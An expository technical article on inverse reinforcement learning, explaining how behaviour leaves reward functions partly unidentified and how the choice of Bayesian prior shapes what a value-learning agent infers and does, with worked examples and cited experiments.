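In a two-state example, a person is either at home or in the park, and can stay or set out for the other place. The discount factor is 0.9, and R gives a reward of 1 for each step that begins in the park. Shaping R with Φ(home) = 0 and Φ(park) = 10 gives R′.

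| Step | R | R′ |
|---|---|---|
| At home, stays | 0 | 0 |
| At home, sets out for the park | 0 | 9 |
| In the park, stays | 1 | 0 |
| In the park, sets out for home | 1 | −9 |

R and R′ predict the same behaviour, even though they seem to describe different people. Under R, the person enjoys being in the park. Under R′, they get nothing from being there, but they love setting out for it and hate setting out for home. At home, setting out is worth 9 and staying 8.1 under both reward functions. In the park, staying is worth 10 and leaving 9.1 under R, compared with 0 and −0.9 under R′. The better choice is always worth 0.9 more, so a Boltzmann-rational person with α = 1 makes it 71 percent of the time in either place, under either reward function.

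### How much freedom remains

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out the whole feasible set for a close relative of the Boltzmann-rational person, one who gets a small bonus for keeping their choices random. Let π(a | s) be the observed probability of action a in state s, and let T(s′ | s, a) be the probability that the action leads to s′. For any function v that assigns a number to each state, the reward function

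f(s, a) = (1/α) log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′), summed over next states s′,

produces exactly the policy π, and v(s) is then the value of being in state s. No other reward functions produce that policy. The logarithm of an action's probability shows how far the action's value falls short of the state's value, so behaviour reveals the gaps between actions within each state but nothing about v.

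Counting gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find. The policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must sum to 1, which leaves n free. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, unlimited data would supply 9,000 independent numbers to determine 10,000 rewards, leaving 1,000 free.

One choice is to set v to zero everywhere. Every state is then worth the same, so the person has no reason to look ahead and takes each action for its immediate reward. Cao and colleagues point out that many IRL methods tacitly assume such a short-sighted person. The same behaviour also fits people who plan far ahead but have different rewards.

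A known deadline can remove nearly all of this freedom. On the last step there is no future to plan for, so a person with reward function R doesn't mind whether they stay at home or set out, while a person with R′ is eager to set out. Cao and colleagues proved that behaviour under a known deadline determines the reward function up to a constant if the rewards stay the same over time, the agent knows the reward for the final state, and the available actions lead to sufficiently varied paths. In a world without chance, it is enough that the person can stay put in the starting state and reach every other state within d steps, and that the episode lasts at least d + 1 steps. The home and park example needs only two steps. But the agent has to watch many episodes with the same known deadline, and few of the situations in which people reveal their values repeat in this way.

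### What different kinds of data leave open

Skalse and colleagues did the same analysis for several kinds of data, assuming an unlimited amount of each. They allow rewards to depend on the next state, which adds another ambiguity. If an action leads to either of two outcomes with equal probability, rewards of 4 and 0 for those outcomes have the same average as rewards of 2 and 2. Behaviour depends only on the average, so it can't show how the reward is divided between the outcomes.

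| What the agent observes | What remains open |
|---|---|
| All the best actions in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions best, including the size of every gap between better and worse actions |
| Boltzmann-rational choices in every state, with α known | Potential shaping, and how reward divides between an action's possible outcomes |
| The same choices, seen only along the paths a person takes | The same, plus all rewards for steps the person could never reach |
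| Noisy comparisons of whole paths, with the noise level known | Shaping with an equal potential in all starting states, plus all rewards for steps out of reach |
| Noisy comparisons of path fragments of any length, with the noise level known | Only rewards for steps that cannot happen |
| Error-free comparisons of path fragments | At least the scale, and in some environments more |

Comparisons of fragments reveal so much because a fragment can start and end anywhere, so the potentials no longer cancel. The agent can compare a single step with doing nothing, which measures the reward for that step directly. Noisy comparisons are more informative than perfect ones because the frequency of errors shows how close two options are in value, while a perfect judge reveals only their order. Skalse and colleagues warn that this result depends heavily on the errors following the Boltzmann formula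 exactly.

The agent may learn even less about places the person never visits. Suppose a casino is also one step from home, and a person with reward function R, who never makes mistakes, never goes there. The agent can infer that being in the casino is worth less than the park's 10. Any lower number fits, so the person might find casinos slightly dull or might expect to be ruined. A Boltzmann-rational person would eventually go in, and the agent could learn from their behaviour there. For such a person, only the rewards in places they cannot reach are completely unconstrained by their behaviour.

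Researchers often respond to the ambiguity by choosing one reward function from the feasible set and estimating it. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a least-squares rule to make the choice and proves how accurately a limited number of observations can recover the chosen function. The guarantee concerns the estimate's distance from that function, which may be far from the person's own.

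### The part of the prior that data never change

A Bayesian agent can keep a probability for every reward function in the feasible set instead of choosing one. To see where those probabilities come from, we can let φ stand for everything about the reward function that behaviour determines, and ψ for the rest. For the people that Cao and colleagues consider, φ is the policy and ψ is the function v. We can write any prior over the two as p(φ) × p(ψ | φ).

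Because behaviour leaves ψ open, the probability of the data D depends only on φ. Bayes' rule then gives

p(ψ | φ, D) = p(D | φ) p(φ) p(ψ | φ) / [p(D | φ) p(φ)] = p(ψ | φ).

The denominator is the numerator summed over all values of ψ, which removes p(ψ | φ) because it sums to 1. Therefore, for any given φ, no number of observations can change the agent's beliefs about ψ. In the lunch example, φ was whether the person prefers the apple, and ψ was whether health or taste explains the preference. Agent B's odds of 9 to 1 were part of p(ψ | φ), so they could not change.

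Econometricians have studied this situation for decades under the name of partial identification. In *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, Poirier (1998) observed that a Bayesian analysis is always possible if the prior is a proper probability distribution, but that there is "no Bayesian free lunch", because for some quantities the posterior is identical to the prior.

Poirier also warned about improper priors, whose total probability is infinite, such as a flat density over all real numbers. In ordinary estimation, data often turn an improper prior into a proper posterior. With potential shaping, however, the likelihood is constant along n directions that extend forever, so a flat prior over all reward functions gives a posterior whose total is still infinite. The agent then has no average reward function to maximise.

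### A region from the data, a distribution from the prior

Moon and Schorfheide (2012), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*, show that as data accumulate, the posterior probability that ψ lies in some range approaches the prior probability of that range given the estimated φ. This holds under regularity conditions, with the Bernstein-von Mises theorem applying to φ. If those prior probabilities vary smoothly with φ, the error is at most a constant divided by √n, where n is now the number of observations.

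Jiang (2018), in *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification*, proved a related theorem that also covers problems where the unknowns don't split neatly into φ and ψ. In the limit, the posterior puts no probability outside the region compatible with the data, and inside the region it depends on the prior. *Bayesian analysis in moment inequality models* adds that the probability outside the region falls exponentially fast.

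One of Jiang's examples, about rounded data, applies equally well to the value of free time. Suppose an agent wants to know the average amount a person would pay for an hour of free time, but the records round each amount down to a multiple of £10. After unlimited observations the recorded average is £20, so the true average lies between £20 and £30. If the prior treats every possible average loss from rounding as equally likely, whatever the true average is, the posterior is the prior cut off at £20 and £30.

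An agent whose prior is flat across this range estimates £25, while one whose prior density halves with every extra £2 estimates £22.56. More data would close this £2.44 gap if the amounts were unrounded, but they are rounded, so the gap is permanent.

The second agent is also 95 percent sure that the true value is below £27.30, although the data give no evidence against £29. Moon and Schorfheide show that this is typical. In large samples, the most probable 95 percent of a Bayesian posterior leaves out part of the region that the data allow. A frequentist 95 percent confidence interval extends slightly beyond the region's edges, because it has to cover the true value at least 95 percent of the time wherever in the region that value lies. They recommend reporting the region and the prior within it alongside the Bayesian interval.

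The prior does lose its influence over the region's boundaries. Liao and Simoni (2013) proved this for a wide class of models in *Semi-parametric Bayesian Partially Identified Models based on Support Function*. Tamer and Walker (2026) extended such results to models of choice in which people's circumstances vary continuously, in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models*. An agent can therefore become justifiably certain about which reward functions are feasible, while its ranking of them still comes from the prior its designer chose.

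Whether that ranking is useful is debated. A non-Bayesian analysis reports only the region, and Gustafson's *Bayesian inference in partially identified models* examines how much a distribution over it improves decisions. Liao and Simoni regard the distribution as an advantage when the prior summarises earlier surveys or historical data, because it adds information that the current data lack. That defence is reasonable for a prior built from evidence about people, but it doesn't apply to one that a programmer picked for convenience, even though the posterior looks equally precise in both cases.

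### Beliefs that move anyway

The proof above holds φ fixed. An agent's overall belief about ψ is an average of p(ψ | φ), weighted by the probability it gives each value of φ, and data change those weights. Learning about φ therefore shifts the belief about ψ if the two are correlated in the prior. Agent B's probability that the person values health rose from 0.09 to 0.9 in this way, because B had assumed that people who prefer apples usually do so for their health.

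*Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (Florens and Simoni, 2021) discusses a model in which the data reveal only the sum of two unknown numbers. Suppose the numbers are the satisfaction a person gets from a meal's healthiness and from its taste. The agent starts with independent normal priors for the two, each with mean zero, and then learns that the sum is 4. This moves both estimates, but the prior determines how the agent divides the 4 between them. If the two priors have the same standard deviation, the estimates become 2 and 2. If the standard deviation for health is three times the one for taste, they become 3.6 and 0.4, because the agent divides the total in proportion to the variances, which are 9 to 1.

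When the two numbers have equal spreads, their difference is independent of their sum. The agent's beliefs about whether health matters more than taste therefore don't change, which is the limitation Poirier described.

A prior can make this kind of ambiguity disappear. An agent that is sure from the start that health and taste contribute equally will conclude with certainty that each is worth 2. Florens and Simoni call this sort of identification "fully artificial". Neither a large change in an agent's beliefs nor a narrow posterior shows that the data helped answer the question.

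### Acting in the old environment and in a new one

Skalse and colleagues treat an ambiguity as harmless for a task if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result on that task.

Watching a Boltzmann-rational person passes this test when the task is to find the best policy in the same environment. Going to the park and staying there is the best policy under both R and R′, so it is also best under any weighted average of them. Two agents with different priors will never agree about what the person enjoys, but both will act with zero regret and do better than the person, who chooses the worse option 29 percent of the time.

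Some kinds of data are insufficient even when the environment stays the same. An agent that has seen only error-free comparisons may know that a person prefers A to B and B to C, but it can't tell whether they would rather have B for certain or an even chance of A or C. That depends on whether they prefer A to B more strongly than B to C.

The problem becomes much more serious when the environment changes. Skalse and colleagues proved that, for every action whose transition probabilities have changed and any expected reward one picks, some reward function gives the action that expected reward and still fits all the behaviour from the old environment. The result assumes that rewards may depend on the next state and that the data do not show how an action's reward is divided among its possible outcomes. Under these assumptions, a badly wrong reward function can fit the data, and only the prior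 could then count against it. The result does not show that a sensible prior would give such a function much weight.

Suppose the path to the park floods, so anyone who sets out from home ends up back at home. Meanwhile, a friend with a car has started driving people to the park if they wait at home. Potential shaping alone would not change which policy is best here. The formula makes the reward depend on where a step ends, and a failed trip that starts and finishes at home earns zero reward under R′, as it does under R. The same is true of the best policy however the transitions change: shaping in this form preserves it, as long as the discount factor stays the same.

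But the old data contain no failed trips, so they fit equally well with a version of R′ that gives a reward of 9 for setting out, wherever the person ends up. Waiting for the friend and then staying in the park is the best plan under R, where it is worth 9, but it is worth nothing under this version of R′. Setting out again and again forever is worth nothing under R and 90 under this version of R′.

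If the agent gives R a probability of p and this version of R′ a probability of 1 − p, waiting is worth 9p and setting out is worth 90(1 − p). The agent will therefore wait for the car only if p is above 10/11, or about 91 percent. An agent that starts with p at 80 percent will keep sending the person down a flooded path, and no amount of data from before the flood could have changed that probability. New options, such as the medicine in the lunch example, cause the same difficulty.

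The agents' predictions now also differ. Under R, the person will usually wait for the friend, while under this version of R′ they will almost always set out. Cao and colleagues connect this with the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 criticism of economic forecasting. Lucas argued that people's decision rules change when their circumstances do, so a model fitted to past behaviour may fail after government policy changes. Because the predictions differ, the person's behaviour after the flood helps distinguish R from R′. Cao and colleagues proved that observing someone in two sufficiently different environments can determine their reward function up to a constant.

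## Is there a neutral prior over reward functions?

When behaviour doesn't settle everything an agent must conclude, the rest depends on its prior, so a designer may want a prior that adds no assumptions of its own. The usual candidate is a uniform prior, but a prior that is uniform over one description of a person's values is not uniform over others, and the choice of description can change what the agent does. Ramachandran and Amir recommend a uniform prior for designers who are "completely agnostic" about a person's rewards. They treat the rewards in different states as independent, citing the principle of maximum entropy, which selects the most spread-out distribution that fits what one already knows.

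### Uniform over what?

Suppose an agent is planning a square garden and knows only that the person wants its sides to be at most 10 metres long. If all lengths up to 10 metres are equally likely, the probability that the person wants sides shorter than 5 metres is 1/2. But if all areas up to 100 square metres are equally likely, that probability is 1/4, because a garden with 5-metre sides has an area of 25 square metres. Choosing the prior with maximum entropy doesn't solve this problem, because the entropy of a continuous quantity also depends on which variable is used to describe it.

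Rewards raise the same problem. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational person with α = 1 chooses between an apple and crisps, and the agent assigns a probability to the person picking the apple between 10 and 90 percent of the time. That probability is 0.44 if the agent's prior is uniform over the difference in value between the two foods, from −5 to 5, but 0.80 if its prior is uniform over how often the person picks the apple.

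With a short list of hypotheses, the result depends on how the designer divides them up. In the lunch example, the agent should give the bitter medicine if the odds of health against sweet taste are above 3 to 1. Equal probabilities for the two give odds of 1 to 1, so the agent withholds it. But a designer might list four health motives, such as living longer and having more energy, alongside sweet taste. Equal probabilities for all five give odds of 4 to 1, so the agent gives the medicine.

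### What Jeffreys priors fix

In 1939 Harold Jeffreys proposed a prior that gives the same probabilities however one describes the unknown quantity, θ. *On Bayesian Data Analysis* (2010) presents it as a remedy for the way flat priors change under redescription. Its density is proportional to

√det I(θ),

where I(θ) is the Fisher information, a measure of how sharply the probabilities of the data change as θ changes. If θ is a list of numbers, I(θ) is a matrix and det is its determinant. Replacing θ with its square stretches some parts of the scale and compresses others, but √det I changes by exactly the amount needed to compensate.

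Let p be the probability of an apple and d the difference in value between the apple and the crisps. The Jeffreys density is proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)) as a function of p, and to √(p(1 − p)) as a function of d. Either way, the probability of a mixed eater is 0.59.

The Jeffreys prior doesn't help with the parts of a reward function that behaviour leaves open. If the apple's value is h + t, for healthiness and taste, choices depend only on the sum. The Fisher information matrix for h and t then has four equal entries, so its determinant is zero. The formula therefore gives a density of zero everywhere, which is not a prior. In a full reward function, potential shaping causes the same problem in as many directions as there are states.

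A designer can use a Jeffreys prior for h + t, but needs another way to set the prior for how that sum splits between h and t. A flat prior over all possible splits will not work, because its total is infinite. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) states that, in general, the posterior is proper only if the prior for the unidentified part, given the identified part, is proper. Jeffreys priors can also fail when each observation comes from one of several distributions, as it might if a person's choices depended on their mood. *Jeffreys priors for mixture estimation* (2015) finds that the posteriors in such models are usually improper.

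Another drawback is that the Fisher information depends on which choices the person faces. An agent with a Jeffreys prior would therefore start with different beliefs about the same person's values if it met them in a kitchen that offered different choices.

Statisticians have since developed reference priors, which maximise how much the data is expected to reveal about a chosen quantity. Berger, Bernardo and Sun explain in *Overall Objective Priors* (2015) that in models with several unknowns, these priors typically depend on which quantity is of interest. They looked for one prior that would work for every quantity, but in their *Rejoinder to Article by Berger, Bernardo, and Sun* (2015) they concede that they no longer expect to find a general solution. This is awkward for a value-learning agent, which can't know in advance which feature of a person's values its next decision will depend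 on.

### Left or right

A uniform prior over rewards also favours some behaviours before the agent has observed any. Suppose a person at a fork can go left to outcome L, or right to a choice between outcomes b₁ and b₂. If the three rewards are independent and uniform over the same range, all six orders of preference are equally likely.

| Policy | When it is best | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Go left (and pick b₁ if ever on the right) | L > b₁ > b₂ | 1/6 |
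| Go left (and pick b₂ if ever on the right) | L > b₂ > b₁ | 1/6 |
| Go right and pick b₁ | b₁ is the best of the three | 1/3 |
| Go right and pick b₂ | b₂ is the best of the three | 1/3 |

Two of the four policies go left, because a policy specifies an action for every state, including those the person never reaches. Going left is best with probability 1/3 rather than 1/2, so the four policies do not get 1/4 each. The same is true under any prior that draws the rewards independently from the same continuous distribution, because the six orders are then equally likely. The Gaussian and Laplace priors that Ramachandran and Amir suggest are examples. With m outcomes on the right, going left is best with probability 1/(m + 1).

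*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves much more generally that, in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep more options open. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, for example, a single outcome is worth 1/2 on average, while the better of two is worth 2/3. Turner and colleagues also note that how likely an action is to be optimal depends on the prior. If the prior assigns probability 1 to only the left outcome having any reward, going left is optimal with probability 1.

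### Giving every policy the same weight

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, consider this tilt a flaw. In their view, a designer who knows nothing about a person should use a prior under which the person is equally likely to follow any policy. They call the uniform prior biased because it encodes knowledge the designer doesn't have.

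Their proof for people who never make mistakes essentially uses the left-right example. A person can stay in one state or move permanently to another, where they can choose between two actions. The four rewards are uniform between −1 and 1, so the possible reward functions fill a four-dimensional cube with a volume of 16. As the discount factor approaches 1, the one-off reward for moving stops mattering. A policy of staying in the first state and taking a particular action in the second is then optimal in a volume of 8/3, or 1/6 of the total.

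The imbalance can be even greater if rewards depend only on the state. Suppose a person can stay in either of two states or switch between them. If they prefer one state, they will go there and stay. Switching back and forth forever is optimal only if the two rewards are exactly equal, which has probability zero.

Lazzati and Metelli also proved that the uniform prior favours some policies when people choose partly at random. In their example, a person with α = 1 chooses repeatedly between two actions, whose rewards are uniform between −1 and 1. The possible pairs of rewards fill a square, and the pairs that produce a given mix of choices form a line across it. Measured along one side of the square, the line has length 2 for a person who picks each action half the time, but only about 1.31 for one who picks the first action a third of the time. Since the two rewards can differ by at most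 2, the prior gives zero probability to anyone who picks one action more than 88 percent of the time.

For people who never make mistakes, the tilt towards some policies averages out if the transition rule is drawn uniformly at random, because each environment that favours one policy over another is as likely as one in which the actions' effects are swapped. This doesn't help an agent that knows which environment the person is in.

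Lazzati and Metelli's alternative limits values and advantages instead of rewards. The value of a state, V(s), is the total discounted reward a person can expect from there if they act as well as possible. The advantage of an action, A(s, a), is the value of taking it once and then acting as well as possible, minus V(s). It is zero for the best action and negative for worse ones. Together they determine the reward function:

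R(s, a) = V(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′) + A(s, a), summed over next states s′.

The new prior is uniform over all reward functions whose values and advantages stay within fixed limits, C₁ and C₂. If a person never makes mistakes in an environment with n states and k actions, then for any policy, the value of each state can lie between −C₁ and C₁, and the advantage of each of the n(k − 1) actions the policy does not choose can lie between −C₂ and 0. After a correction to C₁ for the way each policy stretches volumes, every deterministic policy has the same volume, (2C₁)ⁿ × C₂ⁿ⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾, so staying and moving are equally likely in the two-state example.

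Lazzati and Metelli use this distribution as a mathematical tool, a compromise between trusting an arbitrary reward function from the feasible set and preparing for the worst one. They do not assume that people's rewards follow it.

"Equal weight" is ambiguous for people who choose partly at random, because there are infinitely many such policies. In the apple and crisps example, the probability of a mixed eater was 0.80 when the prior was uniform over how often the person picks the apple. The new prior is uniform over the logarithm of the odds of an apple, up to a cutoff. If no choice has a probability below one in a million, the threshold in Lazzati and Metelli's simulations, the probability of a mixed eater falls to 0.16.

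The equality can also fail when the environment changes. Suppose a person is in one of two rooms and can't leave it. The first room offers two activities and the second offers one. The new prior makes each activity in the first room equally likely to be the better one. Now suppose the second activity starts moving the person into the second room. If C₁ = 1, C₂ = 2 and the discount factor is close to 1, the probability that the person should stay for the first activity falls to 1/3. The prior gives that activity a lower reward on average than the second room, because the activity could be the worse of the original two by as much as 2. Lazzati and Metelli proved that some imbalance remains for every C₂, so their prior guarantees equality in the environment where the person gave the demonstrations, but not in a changed environment where the agent has to apply them.

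### The average reward function

An agent that maximises expected reward needs only the average of the reward functions it considers possible. Lazzati and Metelli derived formulas for this average under their new priors. The table omits constants and positive multipliers, which do not affect the best policy. As before, π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s.

| How the person chooses | Average reward for action a in state s |
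|---|---|
| Always optimally | In visited states, 1 for the person's action and 0 for others; elsewhere, 1/k for every action |
| With a bonus for keeping choices random | log π(a \| s) |
| Boltzmann-rational | log π(a \| s), minus the same logarithm for the most frequent action in s |

The formulas with logarithms assume that the person can reach every state. The average is log π(a | s) because the prior gives positive and negative values of V(s) equal weight, so they cancel. Up to scale, log π(a | s) is also the reward function of Cao and colleagues' short-sighted person, for whom v(s) is zero everywhere.

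In the home and park example, the Boltzmann formula gives an average reward of 0 to the person's usual actions, setting out from home and staying in the park, and −0.9 to their alternatives, so the average reward no longer reflects the park's appeal. After the path floods, setting out gets the person nowhere but still has a reward of 0, while waiting for the friend's car has a reward of −0.9. The agent therefore keeps sending the person down the flooded path. If the person enjoys being in the park, as under R, they lose 9 in reward as a result.

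Lazzati and Metelli proved a general version of this result. If the person visits every state and is either Boltzmann-rational or never makes mistakes, the agent will repeat the person's usual action in every new environment without added constraints, whatever that action now leads to. Lazzati and Metelli also note that Justin Fu and colleagues considered the reward log π(a | s) in 2017 and showed that it could lead to errors in new environments.

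Their simulations show similar behaviour. In one, a person moves right for a few steps on a 10-by-10 grid and then stops. The agent acts on a grid where each arrow moves it in the opposite direction. It aims to repeat the person's actions in the cells they visited, much like an agent designed to match how often the person took each action in each cell. When Lazzati and Metelli instead used an arbitrary reward function from the feasible set, the agent's behaviour had little to do with the person's. The average is therefore a better guide to a person's habits than an arbitrary reward function. But the simulations specify only the person's policy, not their reward function, so they can't show whether the agent does what the person would want.

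The average is easy to learn. Suppose a person who never makes mistakes visits 20 states, the rarest of which appears in a tenth of recorded episodes. By Lazzati and Metelli's bound, 60 sufficiently long episodes are enough to obtain the average exactly with 95 percent probability. If the assumption about how the person chooses is right, any remaining error comes from the prior.

### Policies, rewards or outcomes?

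It is not obvious that a prior should treat policies equally. Suppose that going left leads to a café that serves only soup, and going right leads to a restaurant with 99 dishes. Someone who knows nothing about a stranger's tastes would reasonably expect the stranger's favourite dish to be at the restaurant. A prior that treats the two policies equally must make the café the best choice half the time, so it has to favour the soup more strongly as the restaurant's menu grows, even though that menu doesn't affect how much a person likes soup.

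Treating outcomes equally makes the prior depend on how the designer counts them. Independent rewards give the café a probability of 1/100, which is far too low if the 99 dishes are all variations on one noodle dish. Equal weights for policies similarly depend on how the designer counts actions. If the café has two doors and the designer treats each as a separate action, the café's probability rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Equal weights can also be plainly unreasonable. In the case where rewards depend only on the state, equal weights would give a probability of 1/4 to switching back and forth forever, which nobody who preferred one of the two states would do.

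A more basic objection is that the weights of policies are the part of the prior that data can correct. Once an agent has seen what a person does in every state, the prior probability of that policy no longer matters. Lazzati and Metelli also prove that changing the policy weights in their prior changes the average reward only in states the person never visits, assuming the person never makes mistakes. In the states the person does visit, the average depends on how the prior spreads probability within the feasible set, which treating policies equally does not determine.

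*Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (2011) describes a method that starts with a prior over policies and updates it on the demonstrations. The method then converts the result into a distribution over reward functions, using a second prior over how close to optimal the person's policy is. This conversion still requires a weight for each reward function, so a prior over policies can't replace a prior over reward functions.

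### The subjective Bayesian's answer

Subjective Bayesians regard a prior as a statement of someone's beliefs, so for them a prior without assumptions is a contradiction. *On Bayesian Data Analysis*, however, accepts reference priors as a fallback when prior information is missing, as long as nobody thinks they represent ignorance, a condition it attributes to Dennis Lindley. It also notes that constructing a reference prior requires ranking the unknowns by importance, which already involves some prior information or a subjective choice.

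Designers usually know something about what people want. Ramachandran and Amir give the example of an adventure game in which a player searches a dungeon for treasure. States that differ in only one detail probably have related rewards, since it hardly matters whether a door is locked once the player has reached the treasure. They therefore used an Ising prior, a model from the physics of magnets that links the rewards of neighbouring states. They dropped the independence assumption they had derived from maximum entropy because what they knew about the game made it implausible.

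This approach is the most defensible of those considered here, but hard to carry out in full. In an environment with 1,000 states, potential shaping leaves 1,000 numbers for the prior to determine, and nobody has a considered opinion about each one. A designer has to set most of them by formula, and two designers with the same broad beliefs may pick formulas that lead to different actions. One such formula weights hypotheses by the length of the shortest program that describes them, but the designer must still choose a programming language.

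A prior is easier to judge by the behaviour it implies. Few people could say whether a density over 1,000 numbers matches their beliefs, but most could say whether a stranger is more likely to prefer a café with one soup or a restaurant with 99 dishes. With independent uniform rewards, the restaurant is the better choice with probability 0.99. With equal weights on policies, the probability is 0.5. A designer who finds both figures wrong has learned that neither prior matches their own beliefs.

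## How large is the effect in experiments?

Few researchers have given the same demonstrations to two agents with different priors and compared the results. In the most informative test, replacing a uniform prior with the correct one reduced the error in the inferred rewards by a factor of about four to six, but the agent's actions improved much less and in some cases got worse. More recently, researchers have compared reward models (networks that score a language model's answers) built from different language models. The choice of starting model still affected the scores after training on tens of thousands of human comparisons.

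### A uniform prior and the correct one

Choi and Kim ran this kind of test in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2011), using simulated grids of 24 by 24 and 32 by 32 squares. They divided each grid into regions and drew a reward for each region from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 0.1. An expert who knew the rewards then gave ten demonstrations of 50 steps each. One agent used the same normal distribution as its prior, and another used a uniform prior.

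Choi and Kim also compared two ways of reducing a posterior to a single reward function, taking its mean and taking its peak (the reward function with the highest probability density). The table gives averages over ten datasets. Reward error is the square root of the summed squared differences between the true and inferred rewards, and regret is relative to the expert's policy.

| Estimate | Regions | Reward error, uniform prior | Reward error, correct prior | Regret, uniform prior | Regret, correct prior |
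|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 36 | 3.27 | 0.86 | 1.38 | 2.21 |
| Mean | 64 | 3.78 | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Mean | 144 | 5.67 | 1.36 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| Mean | 256 | 7.89 | 1.71 | 2.24 | 0.90 |
| Peak | 36 | 4.45 | 0.83 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Peak | 64 | 5.68 | 0.94 | 1.63 | 0.41 |
| Peak | 144 | 8.46 | 1.30 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| Peak | 256 | 10.50 | 1.62 | 1.34 | 0.77 |
| Peak | 576 | 13.87 | 2.40 | 1.06 | 0.40 |
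| Peak | 1,024 | 18.21 | 3.17 | 2.17 | 0.87 |

The correct prior gave a much smaller reward error in every row. It reduced regret in seven of the ten rows, by a factor of 1.3 to 4, and increased it in the other three, all of which had only 36 or 64 regions. Each average covers ten datasets, so some of the smaller differences in regret could be due to chance.

Both estimates under the uniform prior had larger reward errors than a guess of zero for all 36 regions, which would give an error of about 1.9 with a reward variance of 0.1. Yet the one with an error of 4.45 led to a regret of only 0.13. An agent can be badly wrong about the size of the rewards and still choose nearly the best route, because the best route depends on how the rewards compare with one another.

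Choi and Kim also tested an older method, maximum margin planning, which they show amounts to a Gaussian prior combined with a different measure of fit. On the grid with 36 regions, its reward error was 0.85, about the same as the best figures in the table, but its regret was high, at 10.74. They attribute this to the small amount of data.

In a smaller example, the prior changes the policy even though the agent has seen the right action in every state. Five states form a chain, with a reward of 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and zero in between. One action moves the agent right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other always returns it to the left end. The best policy is to keep trying to move right. The agent knows that the three middle rewards are zero and has to infer the other two.

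An agent that acts on the posterior mean chooses the wrong action at the left end with normal priors centred on the true rewards, and in the two leftmost states with a uniform prior. This can happen because a Boltzmann likelihood makes reward functions that conflict with the demonstrations less probable but never excludes them, so they still affect the mean.

The posterior's peak gives the right policy under both priors, so Choi and Kim recommend it. But describing the rewards on a different scale can move the peak, just as it can make a uniform prior non-uniform. And an agent that trusts its posterior and wants to maximise expected reward should use the mean instead of the peak.

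### What structure adds

Ramachandran and Amir tested the Ising prior from their adventure game, which links the rewards of similar states, against uniform and Gaussian priors that treat each state separately. They varied the number of states from about 10 to 1,000 and found that the Ising prior gave significantly more accurate reward estimates than the other two. They published the comparison only as curves, did not state the number of demonstrations, and measured reward error but not regret. Given Choi and Kim's results, the agent's actions may have improved considerably less than its reward estimates.

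In their main experiments, Ramachandran and Amir unintentionally tested a wrong prior by giving their agent a uniform prior when they had drawn the true rewards from a Gaussian distribution. The agent still inferred more accurate rewards and chose better policies than Ng and Russell's earlier algorithm. A somewhat wrong prior therefore did not ruin the method, though we can't tell from these experiments how much better the agent would have done with a Gaussian prior.

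Ng and Russell's algorithm has no explicit prior, but it makes similar assumptions in another form. Ramachandran and Amir proved that, when the expert's policy is optimal and fully known, the algorithm returns the peak of the posterior under a Laplace prior. Choi and Kim proved similar results, with various measures of fit in place of the likelihood, for five older methods that work from recorded demonstrations and whose designers also didn't describe their assumptions as a prior. One of these methods corresponds to a Gaussian prior, and the other four, including Ng and Russell's method for recorded demonstrations and the widely used maximum entropy method, correspond to a uniform prior.

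### Newer methods with a single prior

Later work on Bayesian IRL has concentrated on computing posteriors faster, and it usually takes the prior as given. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested their method on a grid of nine squares, using 50 steps of demonstrations and one prior, a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 10 for each square. The posterior mostly concentrated around the true rewards, except at the goal, which was worth 10 and ended the episode. The posterior for the goal's reward included both positive and mildly negative values, because an expert might go there either to collect a reward or to escape negative rewards elsewhere. The negative values were plausible only if the other squares also had negative rewards. A prior that made negative rewards on those squares unlikely would have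 resolved this ambiguity, but the experiment did not include one.

Bajgar and colleagues' 2026 paper covers a variational method, which approximates the posterior with a simpler distribution. In their main grid experiments, they drew the rewards from a normal distribution and used the same distribution as the prior. This is a reasonable way to check the posterior's accuracy, but it removes the risk, which designers face in practice, that the prior is wrong. For the Atari game Pong, they built a prior that treats similar images and similar joystick movements as having related rewards, with hand-set weights for still images and for motion, but they did not compare it with a simpler prior. Of these four papers on Bayesian IRL, only the two oldest compare priors over rewards on the same task.

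The 2026 experiments by Bajgar and colleagues show how much an agent's conclusions depend on its prior in places the expert never visits. On grids of 64 squares, the agent saw five demonstrations of five steps each, so at least 39 squares did not appear in the data. Policies were scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best policy gets 100. Using a correct prior and near-exact samples from the posterior, the agent chose a policy that it expected to score 112 on average but that actually scored 75. It expected the truly best policy to score only 64, mainly because that policy passed through squares about which the agent knew little beyond its prior.

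In another example, an agent knows every reward on a small grid except one. It can cut through the unknown square or go around it, and the only demonstration is consistent with either choice being best. Its prior for the square has mean −1 and standard deviation 10. If it maximises expected reward, it values cutting through at 8.0 and going around at 5.2, so it cuts through. If it instead assumes that each reward is two posterior standard deviations below its mean, the value of cutting through falls to 2.7 and it goes around. A sufficiently pessimistic prior would also make an agent that maximises expected reward go around.

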